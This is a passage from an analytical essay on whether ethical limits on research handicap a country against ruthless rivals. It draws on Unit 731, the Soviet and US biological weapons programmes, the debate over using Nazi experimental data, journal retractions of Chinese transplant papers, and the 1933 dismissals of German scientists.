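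The army was evidently satisfied, because in 1936 it officially established the organisation that historians call Unit 731. University researchers joined from 1938. By the end of 1939 Ishii's network of units employed 10,045 people, almost half of them at its main sites in Tokyo and near the Manchurian city of Harbin. Harris estimates in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that the research cost about $90 million a year in 1998 prices. Specialists widely accept an estimate that 3,000 people were killed at the site near Harbin, and know of no prisoner who survived. Few scientists have had so much money and so little restraint, so Ishii's unit is a good test of premise 1.

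### The immunity deal

American investigators began questioning Ishii's colleagues in September 1945, but the Japanese hid the human experiments from them for more than a year. The Americans learned of the experiments after the Soviet Union, which had captured some of the unit's members, told them that it intended to prosecute. In May 1947 Ishii offered to describe his programme in detail if he, his superiors and his subordinates received immunity in writing.

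In a memorandum to military and State Department officials on 1 July, Edward Wetter and H. I. Stubblefield argued for accepting the deal. They called the Japanese group the only known source of data from "scientifically controlled experiments" on how biological weapons affect people. They wrote that the data's value to national security would "far outweigh the value accruing from war crimes prosecution". John Powell quoted the memorandum in a 1981 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Senator Feinstein (1999) later placed in the Congressional Record (*Japanese Imperial Army Disclosure Act of 1999*). The US government accepted the deal, and American prosecutors never charged Ishii or his colleagues.

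That December Edwin Hill, a senior scientist at Camp Detrick, the American biological weapons laboratory in Maryland, reported on further interviews in Japan. He wrote that American laboratories could not have obtained such information "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". He added that the information had cost the United States 250,000 yen, a "mere pittance" compared with what Japan had spent.

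These documents support premise 1 more directly than any others from the period. In them, people who ran a rival programme said that Japan's methods had produced something they wanted and could not get themselves. According to BioEdge's *US scientists were “accomplices after the fact” in Japanese doctors’ war crimes* (2026), which summarises a journal article on the deal, the push for immunity came from American scientists, who persuaded the army's lawyers.

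But the judgement of July 1947 was partly a forecast, because Ishii was only beginning to hand over his material. Wetter and Stubblefield also wanted to keep the data from the Soviet Union, and a public trial would have revealed it. A government can give up a lot to keep information from a rival even if it has little use for that information.

Tsuneishi (2006), in *New Facts about US Payoff to Japan's Biological Warfare Unit 731*, adds that Army intelligence officers in Tokyo had a financial motive for praising the results of the Japanese experiments on people as highly as they could. They were paying the Japanese doctors from a secret fund that Washington planned to restrict, and a great success would help them keep it. Norbert Fell, the Detrick scientist who questioned Ishii's staff in 1947, thought the same results "somewhat fragmentary", because no experiment had used enough subjects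 for statistically valid conclusions. Tsuneishi argues that the officers' valuation, rather than Fell's, became the accepted one.

The surviving inventory also suggests that the collection was less impressive than what was given in exchange for it. Tsuneishi compiled a table from Hill's report and a Japanese list of specimens taken from 850 dead people, most of them victims of experiments. Only 403 of the specimens, fewer than half, were medically usable.

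### The dispute over quality

Historians have mostly sided with Fell. Sheldon Harris, who wrote one of the main English-language histories of the unit, agreed with the American investigator Murray Sanders that the experiments were "crude" and "ineffective", and judged the data to be of minor significance at best. Sanders's opinion carries less weight than Harris's because his report of November 1945 did not cover the human experiments. Till Bärnighausen examined the data experiment by experiment and found that most of the work lacked rigour. He considered the data collection "reliable and valid" in the studies of tuberculosis, mustard gas and freezing, but the last two had nothing to do with spreading disease.

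Johnson (2021), in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation*, argues that the critics have been too dismissive. According to Johnson, the researchers followed the scientific method in two further lines of work, one on infecting prisoners through food and the other on bombs. In both, they framed a falsifiable hypothesis, tested it, and used the result to plan the next test. They repeated the food experiments with variations until they could rank the results. When the bombs failed, they accepted the failure and tried other approaches.

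Johnson also concludes that Japan had the data on humans, the information on ways of delivering the weapons, and the "adequate" field trials that the Americans were looking for, and that the results of the experiments shaped three attacks on Chinese targets between 1940 and 1942.

This defence sets a low bar for rigour. Someone who guesses that a method will infect people, tries it on five or six prisoners and then tries a variation has met Johnson's three conditions. Johnson answers the objection about small samples by saying that sample size is not one of the conditions, but Fell's complaint was that groups this small could not support firm conclusions. The control group Johnson identifies in one experiment was uncontaminated food, and Johnson's account mentions nobody who ate it. The main finding about the bombs was that they did not work, which the unit could have learned without prisoners.

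One weakness of the evidence is that Johnson's account of these experiments depends on testimony from a trial at Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, where a military court convicted twelve captured Japanese in December 1949. American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda, although their own investigators had privately confirmed the outline of the story in 1947. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, report that documents found since then in Japan, including an officer's journal, have confirmed the times and places of attacks. The testimony is therefore good evidence that the experiments and attacks took place.

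The trial testimony is much weaker evidence that the attacks succeeded. The prosecutors wanted to prove that Japan had caused epidemics, and the accused were prisoners with little to gain by contradicting them. The Japanese army had burned most of the unit's records, so nobody could check the answers. When an investigator suggested to one of the unit's scientists that epidemics had followed the 1942 attacks, he replied "Yes", but the passage Johnson cites gives no number of victims. Other witnesses repeated what they had heard from Ishii, who had a programme to promote.

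### Attacks that struck Japan's own army

The attacks on China are a better test because other people recorded what happened. In October 1940 Japanese aircraft spread plague in the port of Ningbo, and two local researchers later identified 106 people who died. Tsuneishi considers this a military failure because heavy bombers had to fly dangerously low to achieve it. A few months later, Ishii admitted to a superior that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". When Japan attacked the city of Changde in 1941, the Chinese authorities knew what to look for. Tsuneishi puts the casualties there in single figures, while Harris gives at least 500 deaths. Johnson relies on the colonel in charge, who claimed there was a severe epidemic.

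In 1942 the Japanese army used biological weapons on a much larger scale during a campaign in Zhejiang province. More than 10,000 people fell ill and over 1,700 died, mostly of cholera. According to Tsuneishi, all were Japanese soldiers who had advanced into an area their own side had just contaminated. Afterwards the general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons.

These figures come from a Japanese medic whom American forces captured in 1944. He had seen the statistics at a unit headquarters in Nanjing and believed that the real numbers were higher, because it was common practice to "pare down unpleasant figures". One prisoner's memory is weak evidence, and some of the soldiers may have caught cholera naturally. But he had no obvious reason to invent a Japanese disaster, and the general staff's loss of confidence is consistent with his account. Johnson counts the 1942 attacks as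 a successful field trial and does not mention the Japanese casualties, despite citing Tsuneishi's essay on another point.

Harris describes a similar failure in 1939, when Ishii's men tested their weapons against Soviet troops at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border. None of the tests worked, and related epidemics caused at least 1,300 Japanese casualties. Tsuneishi mentions only one Japanese death, so the scale is uncertain. Ishii nevertheless convinced his superiors that the tests had succeeded, and the emperor commended his unit. This counts against premise 3, because the programme harmed Japanese soldiers and Ishii misled the generals deciding whether to fund it.

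The number of Chinese victims is the strongest evidence that Japan's programme produced effective weapons. Official Chinese archives list about 700 victims of deliberately spread plague between 1940 and 1944. Harris, who includes other diseases and many attacks on villages, estimates hundreds of thousands of casualties. If he is right, Ishii's weapons were far deadlier than Tsuneishi's account suggests. But the attacks did not win the war for Japan, and Johnson writes that the army mounted them to test the weapons rather than to change the course of the war.

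### Whether Japan was ahead

Powell thought that by 1945 Japan had gained an "undisputed lead" in biological weapons, chiefly because its scientists had experimented on people. The stocks and equipment he described as unmatched were large, but human experiments are a poor explanation for their size, because stocks are produced in factories. Japan had also started almost a decade before the United States, which opened its programme only in 1942. Harris judges that the scientists at Detrick had made "astonishing progress" with traditional methods by the end of the war. The article that BioEdge summarises suggests, as an acknowledged conjecture, that the scientists saw their own progress as slow.

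The Americans later found a partial substitute for the data they had acquired from Unit 731. In Operation Whitecoat, which ran from 1954 to 1973, the US Army recruited some 2,300 soldiers as volunteers, most of them Seventh-day Adventists who objected to bearing arms. Doctors infected some of them with treatable diseases. This gave the army the kind of human data that Hill had thought out of reach in 1947, but only for illnesses that were unlikely to kill. The data that the Americans could have got only from Unit 731 were therefore mostly on deadly diseases, and Fell's criticism applies to those data too.

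### The American renunciation and the Soviet expansion

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and confined further research to defence. His decision counts as an ethical constraint because he justified it on safety grounds, saying that such weapons could have uncontrollable consequences. The constraint was easy to accept because the United States already had nuclear weapons.

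The American programme was not flourishing when Nixon gave it up. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed participants on both sides of the Cold War, compares it with the Soviet programme. She blames its weakness on poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority, and her chapter on it is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure". Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the book at length in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

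At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to start a new biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, using microbes found in nature. The new programme was to use genetic engineering, which scientists were then just developing, to create strains better suited to war. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

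In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons work, but kept expanding its secret weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists article about a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992.

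Soviet leaders may not have known that they were the only ones breaking the rule. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that American intelligence spread false stories about a secret American programme continuing after 1969. Soviet officials believed the stories and increased production of at least one weapon in response. If this is right, Soviet leaders thought they were keeping up with an unconstrained rival, and American deception undid part of the benefit of American restraint.

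### What secrecy did to output

The Soviet programme produced large quantities of biological agents. Eden and colleagues repeat a defector's account of "hundreds of tons" of one agent and scores of tons of others. These quantities show that the state could manufacture known types of weapon. The second-generation programme was supposed to deliver new types, and its results look poorer. The publisher's summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) describes biological weapons development as "rarely achieving the expected results whatever the magnitude of investment".

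Her explanation begins with tacit knowledge, the practical skill scientists pick up by working beside someone who has it. Written instructions never contain all of it, so a laboratory that receives only the documents may fail to repeat a result. Scientists who can visit one another and discuss what went wrong solve such problems fairly quickly. A secret programme that clears each group of staff to know only its own part of the work makes these conversations difficult or illegal. In the Soviet case, rigid planning, shortages and political interference added to these problems. Scientists concentrated on following the correct procedures, and some faked their results.

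According to Zilinskas, the programme was so compartmentalised that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions on the weapons they were helping to develop. Their scientists learned about some of the programme's achievements when military colleagues let things slip at work or while relaxing.

Breaking the rules created much of these programmes' need for secrecy, and the resulting delays were one disadvantage of ignoring ethical constraints. After the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its weapons scientists could not publish their main results or invite foreign experts to criticise them. Ishii's researchers had a similar problem. They published some of their findings but described their human subjects as "monkeys", so a reader who believed them would have applied the results to the wrong species.

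Secret projects can still succeed. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years under strict secrecy, and the Soviet nuclear programme also succeeded. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, Robert Oppenheimer insisted that the scientists talk freely among themselves, which suggests that restricting communication within a project does more damage than keeping the project secret from outsiders. Fear can do as much harm as either. Eden and colleagues cite research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists gave their dictators unrealistic reports of progress.

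These verdicts on Soviet output rest on incomplete evidence. The official documents remain classified, and Ludgate (2012) notes in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that secrecy has left historians with few sources, many of them flawed. Most of the insiders who spoke about the programme came from Biopreparat, so the military laboratories may have achieved more than outsiders know.

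### What the United States lost by stopping

Nothing that happened before the Soviet Union collapsed made the United States regret its 1969 decision to give up biological weapons. No Soviet biological attack is known, and American nuclear weapons deterred any large one. The United States also stayed ahead in the underlying science. Zilinskas describes Soviet biology as so far behind that researchers "played the military card", promising weapons to get money for genetic engineering. American scientists had helped invent genetic engineering techniques in open laboratories.

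A defender of the Soviet decision could reply that a weapon nobody uses may still be a real capability. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet few people would call nuclear arsenals worthless. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, so at least one Soviet agent could kill when airborne. Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until scientists began defecting in 1989, so in an earlier war the Soviet Union might have surprised an enemy that had few suitable vaccines ready. Some of the capability may have outlasted the Soviet state. Theriot, in a review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's warning that the Russian defence ministry keeps a "residual ability" to maintain the programme.

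The reply has force, but less than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. A nuclear arsenal deters because the enemy knows it exists, whereas the Soviet government denied having biological weapons and so could not openly threaten anyone with them. They would have been useful only once a major war had begun, when Soviet missiles could already destroy American cities. An American stockpile of biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones. Vaccines and early detection might have, and Nixon's decision still allowed research on both. American defenders may still have lost some insight into what an attacker could do, because people learn things by building a weapon that they do not learn from defensive research alone.

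The evidence therefore counts against premise 4 in the case of biological weapons, since the United States held back unilaterally for two decades and did not lose the Cold War. It is less relevant to technologies for which the restrained side has no substitute. Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States kept its nuclear weapons, and a country that gave up its most powerful weapon would be taking a much greater risk.

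## Whether data from unethical research can be used

After the Second World War, the United States read the Dachau reports and bought the results of Unit 731. It got findings from forbidden experiments without doing them, and a constrained country that is willing to do this loses less through its restraint. Many doctors and scientists think no country should use such data. Their debate often conflates three questions: whether the data are valid, whether it is right to use them, and whether refusing to use them discourages similar experiments.

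### Good data and permissible data

Some critics settle the moral question by denying that the data are reliable. Robert Pozos, the physiologist who defended the accuracy of the Dachau hypothermia data, planned to republish them with his own evaluation in the New England Journal of Medicine. As Cohen recounts, the journal's editor, Arnold Relman, vetoed the plan, saying that the experiments violated human standards so grossly that they were "not to be trusted at all".

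A cruel researcher can still take accurate measurements. The American Medical Association's *Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022) includes a 1998 report's concession that bad ethics "do not necessarily produce unreliable knowledge". The bioethicist Tom Murray, quoted by Sholiton in *Scientists Debate The Use Of Tainted Data From The Nazis*, suspected that scientists call such research worthless to reassure themselves that people like them could not have done it. Cruelty did damage the measurements at Dachau, but critics had to show this from the records.

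People can also disagree with using data they consider valid, or use data they have reservations about. Pozos thinks the Dachau data are valid but concludes that nobody should use them as a scientific benchmark, because doing so treats the dead as physiological specimens. John Hayward, a survival-suit researcher, had reservations about the data but used them.

The journal's own position was hard to maintain. In 1990 it published an article by Robert Berger attacking the experiments, and Berger had to describe the results to criticise them. Readers wrote in to complain that the journal had printed data it was supposed to ban.

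### Arguments for use

Most people who defend using the data argue that it might save lives. Kristine Moe, a journalist who interviewed researchers and ethicists for a 1984 article, proposed that scientists use Nazi data only if the data are clearly valid, no other source exists and the user acknowledges the horror behind them. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan once took a similar view. In *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (2021), he recalls arguing some 30 years earlier that using such information is justifiable as a last resort to save a life or prevent intense suffering.

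Cohen supports this position with an analogy in which a doctor murders one patient by removing his heart, and a second patient will die without a transplant. Throwing the heart away would not help the first patient and would kill the second. But a transplanted heart is very likely to save its recipient, while Cohen admits that a table of body temperatures only might save someone. The American Medical Association's rule permits use only where lives "would certainly be lost" otherwise. Hardly any data could meet that standard, because doctors can seldom be certain in advance that data will save lives.

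Others hold that knowledge is morally neutral. The chemist Alan Nixon titled a 1988 essay *If The Data's Good, Use It--Regardless Of The Source*. He is right that a measurement doesn't become false because a criminal made it. But publishing and citing are choices, and they give the work credit and authority. Caplan adds that useful findings become part of general medical knowledge, until doctors who rely on them no longer know where they came from.

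A third argument is that using the data gives the victims' suffering some meaning. The American Medical Association's report points out that opponents can argue the reverse, that each new use prolongs the crime. Both arguments assume that later events can change how wrong a past act was. A sailor saved by the data would have good reason to be grateful for it, but his rescue would not change how unjust the prisoners' deaths were.

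### Arguments against use

Opponents say that using the data makes the user complicit. In *Reject Nazi Data*, a reply to Nixon, Fink argued that a society that knowingly uses such results tacitly endorses how the experimenters got them. The American Medical Association's report answers that this attributes the experimenter's attitude to the later user. Doctors do not endorse the crime if they describe it, condemn it and explain why no other data will do. Fink's objection applies better to papers that omit the data's origin, as Cohen found medical papers often did.

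The objection that using the data insults the victims depends partly on what the victims think, and they disagree. Pozos reports that relatives of Dachau prisoners worry that continued use expresses support for Nazi ideas, but that a few survivors consider it permissible. Susan Vigorito, whom Josef Mengele experimented on at Auschwitz when she was a small child, objected to the word "data" and said that she was the real data. Jay Katz of Yale wanted the experiments published in full, so that nobody could deny them, but never used by doctors. This would address the worry that silence about the results would help people forget the crime.

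Marcia Angell, an editor at the New England Journal of Medicine, argued in 1990 that journals should refuse unethical research, partly because publication is one of its rewards. This argument predicts that refusal would discourage such research, which can be tested against evidence. It applies mainly to living researchers, since the Dachau experimenters are dead. The idea was already old by 1990. According to Brackbill and Hellegers, in *Ethics and Editors*, people had repeatedly suggested it over 25 years, but a survey reported in 1966 found that most medical editors did not think that checking researchers' ethics was their job.

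### The phosgene dispute

In March 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide what to do with Nazi data in one of its drafts. The draft was about phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics and pesticides. The agency wanted to know how different doses affect people, particularly those living near the factories, and until then it had relied on animal experiments. Some of its scientists noticed that the draft cited tests on "prisoners of war", looked up the source, and found that the prisoners had been in a concentration camp.

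Otto Bickenbach, a doctor at the German-run university in Strasbourg, had tested a drug for bladder infections on animals and believed that it protected the lungs against phosgene. *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* (Schmaltz, 2017) describes how the SS then gave him access to prisoners at Natzweiler, a camp in occupied Alsace. Between June and August 1944 he exposed 40 of them to the gas. He gave the drug to 32 and left eight unprotected. Fourteen developed fluid in the lungs, and four, all German Sinti, died.

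Twenty-two EPA employees, many of them scientists, wrote to the agency's head, Lee Thomas, to protest the use of data from Nazi experiments in a report on gas. Time quoted some of them as arguing that using the data "debases us all" and gives the experiments legitimacy. *Head of E.P.A. Bars Nazi Data In Study on Gas* (Shabecoff, 1988) reports that they also doubted the data's scientific value. Thomas barred the data from the report and asked a committee of senior scientists to write a policy for future cases.

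The doubts had some basis. Cohen writes that Bickenbach's report didn't record the prisoners' sex or weight, or how he had measured the fluid in their lungs. Todd Thorslund, whose consulting firm had prepared the draft, replied that sex and weight hardly matter with a gas this toxic, because the concentration in the air determines the harm. He also saw the prisoners' poor health as an advantage, since a limit based on weak people would protect the most vulnerable residents. This is a fair reply about the choice of subjects, but it doesn't explain how anyone could use measurements made by an unknown method.

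Schmaltz nevertheless concludes that the experiments produced new data that could not have been obtained otherwise. That may be true of data from deliberately exposing people to lethal amounts. However, only the eight unprotected men directly showed what the gas does to an untreated person. Bickenbach also raised the dose of gas from one group to the next while reducing the dose of the drug, so the effects of the gas and the drug are hard to separate.

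Thomas said that similar information could come from animals and from the medical records of workers exposed by accident. But two years later, in 1990, the EPA itself judged the health data on phosgene inadequate for setting a reference concentration, roughly the amount that people can breathe every day for life without appreciable harm. The Natzweiler results could hardly have filled this gap, because they came from brief exposures to dangerous concentrations and the agency needed to know about small amounts over many years. The results might have been more useful for planning how to respond to a factory accident.

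The agency later had to consider less extreme cases. In 2003 a court ruled that it had to make regulations before it could refuse to consider manufacturers' tests on people. Fox News' *EPA Reviews Poison Tests on Humans* describes the interim policy that followed, under which the agency accepted a study unless it was fundamentally unethical or had significant deficiencies.

### The Pernkopf atlas

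Eduard Pernkopf, a Viennese anatomist and committed Nazi, began an anatomical atlas in the 1930s that is widely regarded as accurate. Its artists painted dissected bodies in great detail, and some of them worked swastikas or SS symbols into their signatures. In 1998, a University of Vienna inquiry found that Pernkopf's institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people during the Nazi period. The publisher no longer prints the atlas, but some surgeons still consult old copies, especially for operations on nerves.

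In its report, the American Medical Association used the atlas as its example of material that doctors can replace. It claimed that modern photographs and computer models are "actually superior teaching tools", though it also mistook the paintings for photographs of Nazi experiments. Surgeons who keep the atlas disagree, because a painter can separate structures that look alike in a photograph. Susan Mackinnon, a nerve surgeon who has used it, argues that doctors also have a duty to recount its history.

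If Mackinnon's side is right, the atlas has no full substitute today. But its quality did not depend on the executions. The artists could have painted donated bodies, as other anatomists' artists have done, and the regime's killings only gave the institute more corpses to choose from. Even a useful product of an unethical programme may therefore owe little to the unethical conduct. The report also mentions Vesalius, whose 1543 anatomy, a founding work of the subject, came from dissecting executed criminals.

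### Transplant papers from China

Refusal to publish can affect living researchers more than dead ones. Journals have tried it most extensively with research on Chinese transplant surgery. According to *Human rights violations in organ procurement practice in China*, prisoners supplied over 90% of the organs transplanted there before 2010. In December 2014 officials announced that the practice would end, but the law did not change.

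Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist at Macquarie University, and her colleagues reviewed the English-language research from this system in 2019. They identified 445 papers from China that did not adequately show where the organs came from or whether the donors had consented, and called for journals to retract them. They concluded, in a passage reproduced by BioEdge, that the field had failed to apply its own ban on publishing research that used material from executed prisoners.

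*Retraction* (2019), a notice in the journal PLOS ONE, concerns a study of liver cancer patients who had received transplants between 2004 and 2008. It reports that when the journal questioned the researchers, they said that most of the organs at their hospital in those years had come from executed prisoners. The study examined how patients fared after surgery, which doctors elsewhere can investigate using organs from consenting donors.

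Medical Brief reports that the journal Liver International asked one paper's authors, and then their institution, for evidence about the source of the organs in the paper. When neither replied, the journal retracted the paper and banned the authors for life.

Journals have been slow to act since then. They first retracted 30 papers and attached warnings to 13 more, Retraction Watch reported. Its *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025) counted only 44 retractions among the 445 papers by October 2025. Thirteen of those retractions came that year and cited the review directly. Rogers thought the recent increase might be due to a volunteer with a campaign group, who had emailed every journal on the list. Rogers and her colleagues had not themselves followed up with the journals. Elsevier, which publishes some of them, said it had first learned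 of the problem in August 2023.

A penalty applied to only a tenth of the suspect papers is a weak deterrent. The retractions also cannot have caused China's 2014 announcement, because they came later. Earlier foreign criticism may have helped, but the hospitals had stronger reasons than publication to use prisoners' organs, since patients needed transplants and paid for them.

Screening new papers may work better than retracting old ones. According to an editorial in the journal Transplantation, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Research retracted following suspected organ harvesting*, a number of Chinese authors already knew that the journal would return any manuscript that did not state the source of the organs. This policy gives authors a reason to find out where the organs came from, but also a reason to lie, and an editor on another continent usually can't verify what they state.

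Chinese surgeons can also publish in Chinese journals, over which English-language journals have no control. BioEdge's *Chinese doctors have participated in organ donation executions of prisoners* reports that Matthew Robertson and Jacob Lavee searched 124,770 Chinese-language transplant papers from 1980 to 2015, examined 2,838 closely, and found 71 in which the surgeons had apparently removed organs without properly establishing brain death. If Chinese journals had also refused these papers, Robertson and Lavee would not have had this evidence.

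### DNA from Chinese minorities

The genetics papers raise a different problem, because the researchers took samples from living people. Yves Moreau, an engineer at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has spent years challenging studies that use DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. He argues that people under such heavy police surveillance cannot freely refuse to give a sample, and that the research may help police identify and track them.

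In February 2024 an American journal, Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine, retracted 18 such papers. California Insider's *Due to Ethics Concerns, US Journal Retracts 18 Genetics Studies* reports that eight of the journal's 25 editorial board members had resigned after Moreau raised his concerns. Moreau called retraction "a penalty to which researchers pay real attention". But he was frustrated that the journal had probably acted only under pressure from board members and the US National Institutes of Health, when it could have applied established standards.

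Moreau is well placed to judge what researchers care about, but police forces have other priorities. A retraction can remove a paper from a geneticist's CV, but the police keep the samples and any database built from them. In both Chinese cases, the journals could withhold only publication, which was a by-product of the practice.

### What a constrained rival can copy

If everyone can use the results, a ruthless country's advantage lasts only until others obtain them. Suppose a ruthless country finds an antidote in 12 months by experimenting on prisoners, while a country that insists on consent would need 48 months. If the ruthless country publishes in month 15, its lead shrinks from 36 months to three, plus the time the other country needs to put the results to use. Premise 2 then fails, even though the constrained country could not have made the discovery quickly itself.

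A country that copies research may learn a dose from a paper, but not the tacit knowledge that a difficult procedure requires. It must also be willing to use the data. Refusing to use tainted data is itself an ethical constraint, and it adds to the disadvantage of not doing the experiments. The American Medical Association's rule keeps that disadvantage small where it would be most serious, because it allows use when no other data exist and lives depend on them. It makes no exception for military or commercial advantage, and Caplan rejects national security as a justification altogether.

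Governments have been less strict. Caplan found that the armed forces of many countries, including the United States, had used the Dachau findings. Under Operation Paperclip, the American government recruited German scientists to help in the arms race with the Soviet Union, and some of them may have been involved in lethal experiments. Countries that put ethical constraints on their own experiments have often used what others learned from unethical ones, which makes it less convincing that these constraints must cause them to fall behind.

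Journals can penalize an unconstrained rival by refusing to publish its unethical research. Its scientists then lose recognition abroad, as well as the referees and foreign readers who might have found their mistakes. Journals can also withdraw credit for a published paper without stopping others from learning from it, because a retracted paper usually stays online under a notice. But the penalty may be weaker if researchers come to expect that foreigners will use their results whatever the journals do.

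### Secret results

Copying and refusing to publish have little effect on secret research, because rivals cannot read it and the researchers don't expect foreign journals to publish it. Schmaltz notes that most findings on chemical weapons have never been published, and that German agencies and companies began systematically destroying their records in the autumn of 1944. The Allies obtained the Dachau reports only after Germany had lost, so they could not use the results during the war, when those results might have given Germany an advantage.

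Pozos imagines a dictatorship that secretly tests antidotes to nerve agents on condemned prisoners. Its report, which records 20 deaths and data that look reliable, leaks to an American military doctor while the threat is still real. The doctor learns whatever the experiments revealed, but cannot ask the researchers how they took their measurements or whether they left out any failures. Until secret work leaks, premise 2 can hold for it if permitted methods cannot produce the same result. In that case the unconstrained country keeps its whole advantage, but only its own scientists can check the result.

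## Scientists expelled, jailed and coerced in Germany and the Soviet Union

Premise 3 is that a rival's ruthlessness does not lower its own output. The Japanese and Soviet biological weapons programmes gave reasons to doubt this, but much of what they achieved is still secret. The wider record of science in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union is easier to judge. Both governments expelled, jailed or killed many of their own scientists, yet built rockets that no other country could match at the time.

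### The German dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, just over two months after the Nazis took power, a new law expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers, or about 15%. The law exempted people who had fought in the First World War or held their posts since 1914, but some of them, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber, left anyway. The government withdrew these exemptions in 1935.

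The economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals as a natural experiment to study whether good professors make their students successful. This is usually hard to tell, because talented students choose good departments. In 1933, however, the dismissals suddenly made some departments worse and spared others, for a reason unrelated to their students. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin five of its 13, while Hamburg lost none.

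In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) traced the careers of 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. He rated professors by how often later papers cited the articles they had published from 1925 to 1932, and rated each department by its professors' average. He then compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors to the dismissals with the change at other departments. In an invented example, the share of students who published their thesis in a leading journal falls from 40% to 20% at an affected department and from 25% to 20% at an unaffected one. Five points of the first fall would reflect conditions that affected both departments, and the other 15 would be due to the dismissals.

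By Waldinger's estimates, when a department's quality fell by one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a department and the average), a student's chance of publishing in a leading journal fell by 13 percentage points, against an average of 24%. The chance of ever becoming a full professor fell by 10 points, against an average of 19%.

The regime had also dismissed many of its best mathematicians. The 18% of mathematicians who lost their posts in 1933 and 1934 had produced 47% of the field's work, weighted by citations. In a well-known story, the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how mathematics was doing there now that it was free of Jewish influence. Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more".

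The scientists who stayed do not seem to have become less productive. Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) found that losing colleagues at the same university, even very eminent ones, did not reduce what physicists, chemists and mathematicians published. An earlier draft (2008) did find that losing an average co-author cut a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. The abstract of the published version reports only the finding about local colleagues, so the co-author result deserves less weight.

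Departments as a whole did not recover so easily. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of universities. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect was long-term. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary. Eminent scientists attract other good scientists, so departments that had lost them went on to hire weaker people. The difference between the two effects might be smaller today, when more research depends on expensive equipment.

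These studies compare German departments with one another, so they miss any harm that every department suffered equally, such as growing isolation from foreign colleagues, and probably understate the national loss. They also measure publications and careers, which a dictator preparing for war might not have cared much about.

### What the émigrés gave the United States

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, estimated what the United States gained from émigré chemists. They compared 60 technical classes of American chemical patents in which at least one German Jewish émigré held a patent with 106 classes in which other German chemists held patents but no German Jewish émigrés did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

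Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate from the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. It was higher, at 71%. The effect shrank most when they allowed for trends already under way in each class, so the exact figure is uncertain. The increase came mainly from Americans who were new to these fields rather than from established inventors who became more productive. Only 26 dismissed chemistry professors had reached American laboratories, and the United States wasted some of the talent it received. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

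Persecuting scientists adds to *h*, the months a ruthless country loses through its own conduct. If the scientists it expels go to work for the other side, their expulsion also lengthens *L*, the constrained side's lead.

### Why Germany did not build an atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army had started a uranium project by September 1939, weeks before the first American government committee on the subject met. Yet when the war ended, German physicists had not even built a working reactor.

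Cost and timing explain most of this. Early in 1942 army officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they gave up control of the project. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later recalled that the scientists had asked for surprisingly little money. The project remained small, while the United States spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. Even so, the Americans tested their first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

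The German physicists also made mistakes. In 1941 Walther Bothe tested impure samples of graphite and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The project then depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked repeatedly. Some historians think that the army knew purer graphite might work but considered it too expensive, which would make the reliance on heavy water another problem of cost.

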